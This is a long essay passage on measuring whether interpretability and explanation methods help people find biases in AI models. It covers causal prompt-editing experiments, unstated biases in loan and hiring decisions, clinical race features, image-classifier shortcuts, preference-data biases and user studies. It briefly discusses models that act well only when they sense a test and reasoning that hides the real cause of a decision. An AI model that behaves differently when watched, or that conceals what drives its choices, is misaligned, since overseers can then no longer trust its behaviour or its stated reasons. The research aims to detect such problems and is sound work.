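1. The model under study answers 4,714 prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer.
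3. Opus then edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and the pipeline keeps the well-supported cases.

A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. Its function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so the inputs 10 and 2 return whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference. The names therefore shifted the answers systematically, which is a bias in the descriptive sense, though a harmless one.

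Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test explanation tools. They turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that had changed it by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that had changed it by at most 15. Another language model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could consult one activation-reading tool up to five times, but it could not try the edit.

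The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
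| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't improve the results.

### The missing link between cause and behaviour

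Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims to find out why the tools had not helped. The descriptions almost always covered both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three claims (0.6%). Vaguer hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

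Without a stated link, the predictor had to guess which of the many concepts in the output mattered. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the conversation, it had traced the name to the default and answered correctly.

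The tools also made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The same kinds of tools had helped agents find planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as cats in a discussion of physics, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. A natural bias usually depends on something in the prompt, among many irrelevant details. If a tool indicates that a medical model's activations represent the patient's race, this may only mean that it is in the notes.

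It is unclear whether activations lack information about causes or current tools fail to extract it. CHIVE also did not test feature attribution, which is meant to measure influence directly and did better than activation-reading tools on Pando's car buyers.

### The proxy argument

Karvonen and colleagues accept that success on their test would be useless in itself, since anyone who can query the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. They defend the test as a proxy for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well only because its activations represented the situation as a test, even though the model never wrote this down. No clean edit to the prompt can settle that, but a developer can still check whether a tool gives good answers to similar questions that experiments can settle. A tool that fails on those deserves less trust on the harder ones.

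The argument depends on how similar the two kinds of question are, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. In CHIVE, the cause is something in the prompt, which the predictor can read. A tool that reads activations should add most when the cause is not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues reply that many of their cases depend on how the model interprets its input, such as an ambiguous sentence, so its internal representations still matter. That is a fair point, but a lack of uplift could still mean that the tool is poor or that the conversation already contained what the predictor needed.

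CHIVE is also a poor proxy for the biases that worry lenders and employers, because its true claims involve shifts of at least 50 percentage points. The preference for minority religions in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions was a shift of 3.7 points, so CHIVE would have classed it as no effect.

CHIVE may be the strongest argument against using the tools on questions that experiments can settle. It found the causes without reading any activations, for about $1.90 in Opus fees per investigation.

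### Biases missing from the model's reasoning

CHIVE also shows how a model's written reasoning can mislead. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning included the remark that the show had been a big hit. When Opus moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. Asking Qwen for explanations afterwards did not help either, as five other language models predicted the effects of edits no more accurately with those explanations than without them.

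Arcuschin and colleagues searched for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, without access to the models' internal workings. A language model first read 30 applications and proposed attributes that might affect a decision, without seeing any of the tested models' answers. It then wrote instructions for adding each attribute to an application or removing it.

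The search began with about 200 applications and doubled the sample at each stage. It dropped attributes that had little chance of reaching significance on McNemar's test, which cut the cost by about a third. Another language model read the reasoning in the pairs where the decision had changed. The search discarded any attribute that the reasoning cited in more than 30% of those responses, because a reader of the reasoning could have found that bias.

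The shift by religion in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions passed both tests. Across 2,500 applications, it amounts to about 92 extra approvals for applicants from minority religions. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, the model treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. Either response would have seemed like a plausible financial judgment if read alone.

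The search also found biases that earlier manual work on the same hiring data had missed. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description listed no language requirement. Three models favoured loan applicants with good English. Every gender bias the search found favoured women, which matches the result of the forced-choice hiring test by Guey and colleagues.

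To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalise certain attributes. The search found 34 of 40 such biases and always got the direction right. It also correctly discarded all 40 biases that the model had been told to state openly.

The search can only find biases that the first language model lists as candidates. When the researchers repeated the loan task five times with one model, they found a gender bias every time but the preference for good English only four times. Some edits also produced unlikely applicants, such as a Hindu named Miguel Garcia, so the odd combination, and not only the religion, may affect a model's decision. Still, this search is the baseline that an explanation method has to beat for decisions based on text.

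### Race in clinical models

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find troubling associations in two small Gemma 2 models. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and looked for features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded to terms such as "African American". In the smaller model, that feature also responded to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds, and the larger model showed similar associations.

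The ready-made descriptions of the features were often misleading in this setting. One feature labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace had to generate new descriptions from clinical text, and anyone using such a tool in a specialised field may have to do the same.

They then amplified the feature for Black patients while the models judged whether 500 patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points. Race did not appear as a factor in any of the models' reasoning.

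Amplifying the feature shows that it affects the output, but exaggerates what would happen in a hospital. Ahsan and Wallace chose how strongly to amplify it partly by how many "yes" answers this produced. The feature also responds to violence and drug use, so amplifying it may have changed more than the patient's apparent race. Changing the race stated in a patient's notes is a better test of what the model would do in practice.

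Ahsan and Wallace made that change in a second set of tasks, which included assessing the risk of a disease and deciding whether to give pain relief. They found statistically significant differences by race in all five combinations of task and model. They tried to remove the bias by switching off the features related to race, but this barely affected the answers, with small improvements in two of the five cases. Simply telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four cases, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

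Switching off a single feature had worked better on a simpler task, in which the models invented patients with a given condition. It cut the share of invented cocaine users who were Black from 88% to 46%, while asking the model to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64%. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with clinical concepts when a model works from real notes. The tool revealed an association that nobody had planted, but the researchers had already decided to look for race, and on realistic tasks, asking the model to avoid stereotypes usually worked better than switching off the feature.

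### Source tags, logos and fine detail

Image models provide clearer successes. A famous early one comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from people. The researchers applied a feature attribution method to two classifiers trained on a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. The method showed that, for some pictures of horses, the older type of classifier relied mainly on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such tags, which nobody had noticed before.

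Given Clark and colleagues' results with watermarks, the highlighted corner alone would be weak evidence that the classifier relied on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the classifier's decision. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected the second classifier, a neural network whose attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider.

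The neural network had a different fault, which the researchers missed when they inspected its attribution maps by eye but found when they used software to group similar maps. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the maps highlighted the borders. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which showed that the researchers had introduced a bias without realising it.

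*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looks for similar faults in models that learn general descriptions of images, which developers then use to build many classifiers. Its explanation method scores pairs of regions by how much each pair makes the model treat two images as similar.

Kauffmann and colleagues used a model trained on medical images to build a COVID-19 detector with a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. All the positive X-rays came from one collection, while most of the negative ones came from another. The explanations showed that the model treated positive X-rays as similar because they contained written annotations. On negative X-rays from the same collection as the positive ones, the detector gave a false positive in 10 of 25 cases (40%). Kauffmann and colleagues note that a practitioner who knew the source of each image could have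 found this problem by comparing accuracy across sources. The explanations added a likely reason for it.

Pictures of trucks allowed a more direct check. The explanations indicated that CLIP, a widely used image model, relied on logos to recognise garbage trucks, while two other models relied on the truck itself. Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every picture, so that logos no longer helped to identify the type of truck. CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and the other two models' accuracy barely changed. After they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, it scored 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% on those with logos. Earlier work had already found that classifiers use logos for this class, so the bias was not a complete surprise.

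The same approach worked on a system that detects manufacturing defects by comparing products with pictures of flawless ones. Explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore shrank the photographs with better software, which smooths out such detail, and the system missed 26% of defects instead of 4%. Blurring its input slightly restored most of the lost performance. A test on the original photographs would not have revealed this weakness.

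Both studies confirm their explanations by changing the images, and Kauffmann and colleagues also repair the fault and measure again. Neither study compares what the explanations revealed with what a team could have found in the same time without them.

### Biases in preference data

A practitioner can also look for a bias in the data before training a model on it. Chatbot developers often collect preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers to a prompt. The developers may train a reward model to predict these choices, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If people systematically choose answers for a bad reason, the chatbot may learn to give answers that people would choose for that reason.

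Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for such patterns in seven preference datasets. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's, and trained an autoencoder to describe the differences with 32 features. A language model then described each feature in words. For each feature, they fitted the equation

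Pr(people prefer A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z measures how much more answer A shows the feature than answer B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts the total into a probability. The coefficient β shows whether people favour the feature when the answers are equally long.

In data from LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were harmful, and the winning answer often contained unsafe material. To test whether this pattern affects a model, Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 examples that showed it most strongly and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy at choosing safe answers rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its other abilities did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the reward model had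 learned the bias from those votes, although they did not test a chatbot trained with it.

The features are easy to misread. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, yet three quarters of the people choosing described their politics as centre or left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. They call the feature descriptions "only a starting point" and recommend reading examples before acting on a description. A reward model might still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

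The autoencoder found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as one cheaper method, which asks a language model to propose principles that explain people's choices. The cheaper method missed the votes against refusals. But Movva and colleagues note that another method based on prompting had also found many unsafe votes in the LMArena data.

When practitioners know what to look for, they may not need an explanation method. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) uses a toolkit to measure named traits in preference data, and reports that LMArena-style votes reward bold and italic text much more strongly than the choices in a dataset about values do. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a small language model to check the answers in two safety datasets. The model classed 82.2% of the preferred answers in one of them as unsafe. The labels in that dataset mark the safer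 of two answers, even if both are harmful. This simple check revealed a serious problem, but it could not have found the sustainability pattern, because nobody would have thought to check for it.

### Suggesting a bias and confirming it

Supporters of explanation methods often say the methods are meant to suggest hypotheses that other tests can then confirm. This view fits the successes with images and preference data. It also lowers the standard that a method must meet, since the only harm from a wrong suggestion is a wasted test.

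Karvonen and colleagues question how much the suggestions add. They took four cases in which researchers had used a natural language autoencoder to explain a model's odd behaviour, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the cause at least 60% of the time. For instance, the models often guessed that a chatbot answered English prompts in Russian because somebody had translated the prompts in its training data but not the answers.

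That objection is strong when a practitioner already has a strange behaviour to explain, but it matters less when nothing seems wrong. The classifier that relied on padding recognised aeroplanes accurately, so its developers had no symptom to describe. The descriptions were also written by people who knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

Good suggestions also make a bias easier to confirm statistically, because they leave fewer attributes to test. In the earlier example of married loan applicants, the result (p = 0.0016) missed the significance threshold only because the practitioner had tested 40 attributes. If an explanation had narrowed the list to four, the threshold would have been 0.0125 and the result would have passed. This approach is valid only if the explanation and the test use different applications. Otherwise, chance patterns in the data could produce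 both the suggestion and its confirmation.

An explanation is much weaker as confirmation, because several accounts may fit it equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article, and a neuron that is active whenever it does so. If all the doctors in the training data are men, the neuron could represent doctors or men, and only the first would suggest a bias about the profession. To tell which, a practitioner needs sentences about female doctors and men with other jobs.

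Lee and colleagues conclude that an explanation should be falsifiable, hold up on different inputs and predict new behaviour. They note that many features fall short because changing one affects several behaviours or has different effects on similar inputs. One feature linked to refusals in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. A practitioner who finds a feature for a bias therefore cannot assume that switching off the feature will remove the bias.

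When a practitioner can't change one feature of the input without changing others, they can intervene on the model's activations and compare the results of several tools. Ahsan and Wallace's findings are a reason to treat those results with caution.

### From a suspicion to a repair

Suppose an explanation suggests that a lender's model favours married applicants. The practitioner can proceed as follows:

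1. **State the bias.** She writes down the model, the attribute, the kind of input, the decision and the direction: "Given applications in our standard format, this model approves more applicants if they say they are married."
2. **Predict.** Before testing, she decides what result would count against the claim. She might predict that mentioning marriage will raise approvals by at least two percentage points, and that mentioning a hobby will not.
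3. **Intervene.** She changes the marital status and nothing else. A spouse's income could be a legitimate reason for approval, so it must stay the same. She also submits some unchanged applications twice to see how much the decisions vary anyway.
4. **Test on fresh inputs.** She uses applications that played no part in the explanation or in her choice of hypothesis. Some should come from another branch or year, in case the pattern is peculiar to one set.
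5. **Repair.** She can remove marital status from the applications, instruct the model to ignore it, or correct the training data and retrain. It makes sense to try a cheap remedy first.
6. **Measure again.** She repeats the test on new applications, and checks that the model is still accurate and has not begun to favour single people. If she removed the marital status field, changing that field can no longer affect the decision, so she should instead test other signs of marriage, such as the words "my wife" in a covering letter.

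## Estimating what an explanation is worth to its user

A practitioner who follows up a suspected bias spends time on tests, and she may hold back a sound model while she runs them. An explanation method is worth using only if it prevents more harm than this costs her. Over many models, the comparison is

value = expected loss without the explanation − expected loss with it − cost of using it.

The expected loss is the average cost per model of the practitioner's mistakes. Suppose that she can make two kinds. In a miss, she releases a model with a serious bias, and in a false alarm, she stops or delays a sound one. The formula then becomes

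V = p(d₁ − d₀)M − (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)F − k.

Here p is the share of models with a serious bias, M is the cost of a miss, F is the cost of a false alarm, and k is the cost of using the explanation. The detection rate is d₀ without the explanation and d₁ with it, and the false alarm rate among sound models is a₀ without it and a₁ with it.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 10% of models have a serious bias, and a miss costs 100 units. An explanation raises the detection rate from 40% to 50%, but also the false alarm rate from 10% to 20%.

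| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per 1,000 models | 60 | 50 |
| False alarms per 1,000 models | 90 | 180 |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 77% |
| Loss per model if a false alarm costs 5 | 6.45 | 5.90 |
| Loss per model if a false alarm costs 15 | 7.35 | 7.70 |

The explanation prevents 10 misses per 1,000 models, which saves 1 unit per model. It also adds 90 false alarms, which cost 0.09F per model, where F is the cost of one false alarm. The explanation therefore breaks even when F is 1/0.09, or about 11. If a false alarm costs 5, perhaps because an engineer only has to run a quick check, the explanation saves 0.55 per model. If it costs 15, perhaps because a launch slips, the explanation loses 0.35 per model.

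These figures leave out the cost of using the explanation. If a unit is £1,000, a saving of 0.55 pays for 11 hours of an engineer's time at £50 an hour. If the engineer needed longer than that for each model, using the explanation would cost more than it saved.

Simpler measures wouldn't show when the explanation goes from saving money to losing it. The share of correct decisions falls from 85% to 77% whatever a false alarm costs, so a team that looked only at accuracy would reject the explanation even when it saves money, while a team that looked only at detection would adopt it even when it loses money. A satisfaction survey couldn't distinguish the two cases either, because users see the same explanations in both.

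The result also depends on how common serious biases are. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 5, the explanation is worth using only when more than about 4.8% of models are biased. If the loss is 15, the threshold rises to 13%.

An explanation's value also depends on the practitioner's alternatives. If a false alarm means a loss of only 5 and a full investigation always finds the bias, she could investigate every model and lose 4.5 per model in unnecessary checks. She loses 5.90 with the explanation, so using it is better than what she does now but worse than investigating every model.

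Misses and false alarms may also hurt different people. Refused applicants bear much of the harm when a biased credit model goes undetected, while the lender pays for false alarms. A lender that counted only half the cost of a miss would estimate the saving at 0.05 instead of 0.55.

### High scores and clear models

To apply the formula, researchers need to know how explanations change people's decisions. Most of the trials involve people who use a model's outputs but can't change the model, so the trials are only indirect evidence about practitioners. They do show that an explanation can score well on another measure without improving decisions.

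Researchers often compare attribution methods by automatic scores, hoping that a method with a better score will help users more. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 online workers. Each worker saw photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether each label was right. Some also saw an attribution map, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with that label.

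The automatic scores measured how well a map's highlights overlapped a box that people had drawn around the object. The scores' correlation with the workers' accuracy was at most 0.22, so they accounted for no more than about 5% of its variation. For three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

This result counts against these scores more than against automatic scoring in general. A box around a dog marks where the dog is, but the classifier may have used other pixels. The classifier was also right about every photograph in this comparison, so the correlations cannot show whether better maps help people catch its mistakes.

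The maps' benefit depended on the task. On photographs of many kinds of everyday objects, a rule that accepted the classifier's more confident labels was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the labels and confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and adding maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. On dog breeds, which most people know less about, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse whether or not they saw maps.

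Seeing how a model works can make some mistakes harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

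In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of a two-attribute model guessed its predictions best. But on typical apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-attribute black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. In the third, everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people warned about the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

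### Clinicians and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model, in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

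Some of the models were deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray. For a biased model, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Without a model, clinicians made the right judgment 73% of the time. The table shows how far the models changed this.

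| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models, which was not a significant improvement. Without explanations, clinicians lost points mainly by diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, and explanations did little to prevent this. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious faults in the heat maps and stop relying on the model.

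The study was an online survey, and clinicians might behave differently with real patients. People with more technical training might also have understood the heat maps better. The same heat map could be worth far more to a developer, who could spare clinicians the whole loss by withholding the model.

Explanations of ordinary medical models have not always helped much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had attribution maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and because the surgeons always saw the maps last, it may partly come from looking at the scans again. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

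### Mistakes that shift between groups

An explanation can change who suffers from mistakes without reducing their number. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 online workers to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. One model used only words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another used only words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "dance".

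The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone received the same recommendations. Two groups saw LIME highlights of the words one of the models used, and a third group saw no highlights. The recommendations were wrong for six biographies, and each error followed a stereotype. They labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

People were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with the job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with the gendered words highlighted. These differences were not significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%.

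The highlights affected which recommendations people rejected. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gendered words highlighted than when they saw job-related ones. The extra overrides were no more accurate. For example, people rejected the label "teacher" for a woman more often, whether or not she was a teacher.

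Even so, some explanations made the mistakes more equal. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 points more often than they did male professors. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it, even though the recommendations had not changed. An employer who wanted equal error rates might value the smaller gap, but it did not come from people getting better at spotting the model's mistakes.

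Asking people whether the model seemed fair would not have revealed this. People who rated the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations and those who rated it most fair overrode 31%, but the ratio of good overrides to bad ones was about the same at every level of perceived fairness.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 48 people made parole decisions alone, with a model's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's supposed bias. The average gap between a person's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 26.6 points alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with both.

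The researchers had made the charts from random numbers, so they contained no information about a real model. Chance could also explain why the gaps shrank, because people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and luck matters more in small samples. A person with no racial bias who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of roughly 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, but the observed gaps are so close to what chance would produce that the study is weak evidence of any benefit.

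### Why the value is hard to measure

**Serious biases may be rare.** By the earlier sample size formula, a team would need about 385 biased models in each group to confirm that an explanation raises detection from 40% to 50%. To find that many, it would have to audit 3,850 models per group if 10% of its models were biased, and 38,500 if 1% were.

A smaller study would leave the value very uncertain. With 100 biased models per group, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in detection would run from about −4 to +24 percentage points. In the worked example, with a loss of 5 per false alarm, the explanation could then be worth from −0.8 to +1.9 per model, even if the team knew the false alarm rates exactly.

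Planting biases makes it easier to assemble enough models, but researchers must choose how common the biases are. People who find a bias in every second model may search harder than people who find one in every hundred. The formula also requires an estimate of how common serious biases are in practice, which a test on planted biases can't supply.

**The benefit of an explanation depends on the user, the task and the display.** *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value by how much it changes the accuracy of people's decisions, and also considers what they could gain by using the available information well. In its reanalysis of two earlier studies, all three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive text, but explanations did little for people judging a text's sentiment, because they told these people little they didn't already know.

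An explanation could therefore help a new engineer but be worthless to an experienced one who has seen the same fault before. Its value can also change even if its content stays the same. In the apartment experiments, a one-line warning removed the harm from showing the model's weights.

**Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate.** In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people felt that they understood a model better, and trusted it more, after reading explanations written by a language model. These ratings cannot show whether their decisions improved. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measured decisions and found that explanations made people rely on a model more but did not make them more accurate. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at telling which ones to follow. The paper notes that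 this agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations often did not improve decisions compared with predictions alone.

Experts can misjudge the benefit as well. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists rated their trust in a model with explanations at 8.8 on average, compared with 7.3 for the same kind of help without explanations and 8.4 for their own manual work. One participant performed poorly despite saying the explanations had helped, which the researchers interpret as misplaced trust. Questionnaires are nevertheless the usual way to measure trust. Of the 90 studies reviewed in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 relied on surveys and questionnaires.

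**Search time is easy to leave out.** Idahl and colleagues point out that studies often show people only the inputs that reveal a fault, so they don't count the time needed to find those inputs. In their film review example, fewer than 3.3% of inputs contained the word that misled the model. A practitioner who opened explanations at random would need to read about 30 on average to find one with that word, and about 90 for a 95% chance of finding one. At two minutes each, 90 explanations take three hours. A method that groups explanations could therefore be worth more than a slightly more accurate method that does not.

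**The harm prevented by finding a bias early is hard to measure.** If a lender discovers before launch that its model favours married applicants and fixes the model, it can't observe how many people the biased version would have refused, or whether somebody would have caught the fault a week later anyway. Undetected biases leave more evidence because they can lead to complaints and lawsuits, which have dates and costs.

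A company with many teams could get around this by giving the explanation tool to a random half of them, then having independent auditors examine every team's finished models. The difference between the two groups in the number of remaining biases would be an estimate of the tool's effect. The audit would have to be thorough, because a bias that both the teams and the auditors missed would not appear in the count.

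### Whether benefit to the user is the right test

Researchers disagree about what an evaluation should measure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that people's behaviour, not designers' intuitions, should define what counts as interpretable. Taken to its conclusion, this view implies that explanations should be judged only by how much they benefit the user. An accurate explanation that nobody can use prevents no harm, and a practitioner choosing a tool wants to know whether it will improve her decisions.

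Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers must judge faithfulness separately from people's reactions. People cannot recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it, they argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. They also reject tests that score explanations against answers supplied by people, since a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong. By this standard, comparing explanations with the boxes that people drew around objects in Nguyen and colleagues' photographs cannot measure faithfulness.

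Better user performance also does not show that an explanation is faithful. Nguyen and colleagues gave one group maps from software that highlights the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. On a mixture of ordinary and deliberately misleading photographs, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% and 73.9% for the groups with real attribution maps, and the differences were not significant. Judged only by their benefit to users, all three kinds of map would have scored about equally, although one contained no information about the classifier.

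A false explanation can also please people. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which explanations with no information about the model led to about as much trust as real ones. Conversely, the apartment model's weights described its workings exactly and would have passed a test that measured only faithfulness, but seeing them made people worse at catching one of the model's mistakes.

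A faithfulness test can show that an explanation is accurate for certain models and inputs. For example, if the explanation is a list of rules, a tester can count how often the rules give the same decision as the model. Because the test involves no users, it cannot show whether an engineer would notice the important rule or know what to do about it. A user study can show that a particular group makes better decisions with a particular display, but not why, so there is no guarantee that the benefit will last when the model changes.

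Researchers can test whether a benefit comes from the explanation's content by giving another group explanations of a different model. If both groups improve equally, the content is not responsible. The participants might have improved because they looked at each case for longer or became more suspicious in general.

The two standards overlap more when people have to name the biases of several models with different faults, as in the hiring-model study suggested earlier. A method whose output did not depend on the model could not lead people to the right fault each time. If people succeed with an explanation and fail without it, the explanation must contain some accurate information about the models. If they fail with it too, a separate faithfulness test can show whether the team should improve the display or find another method.
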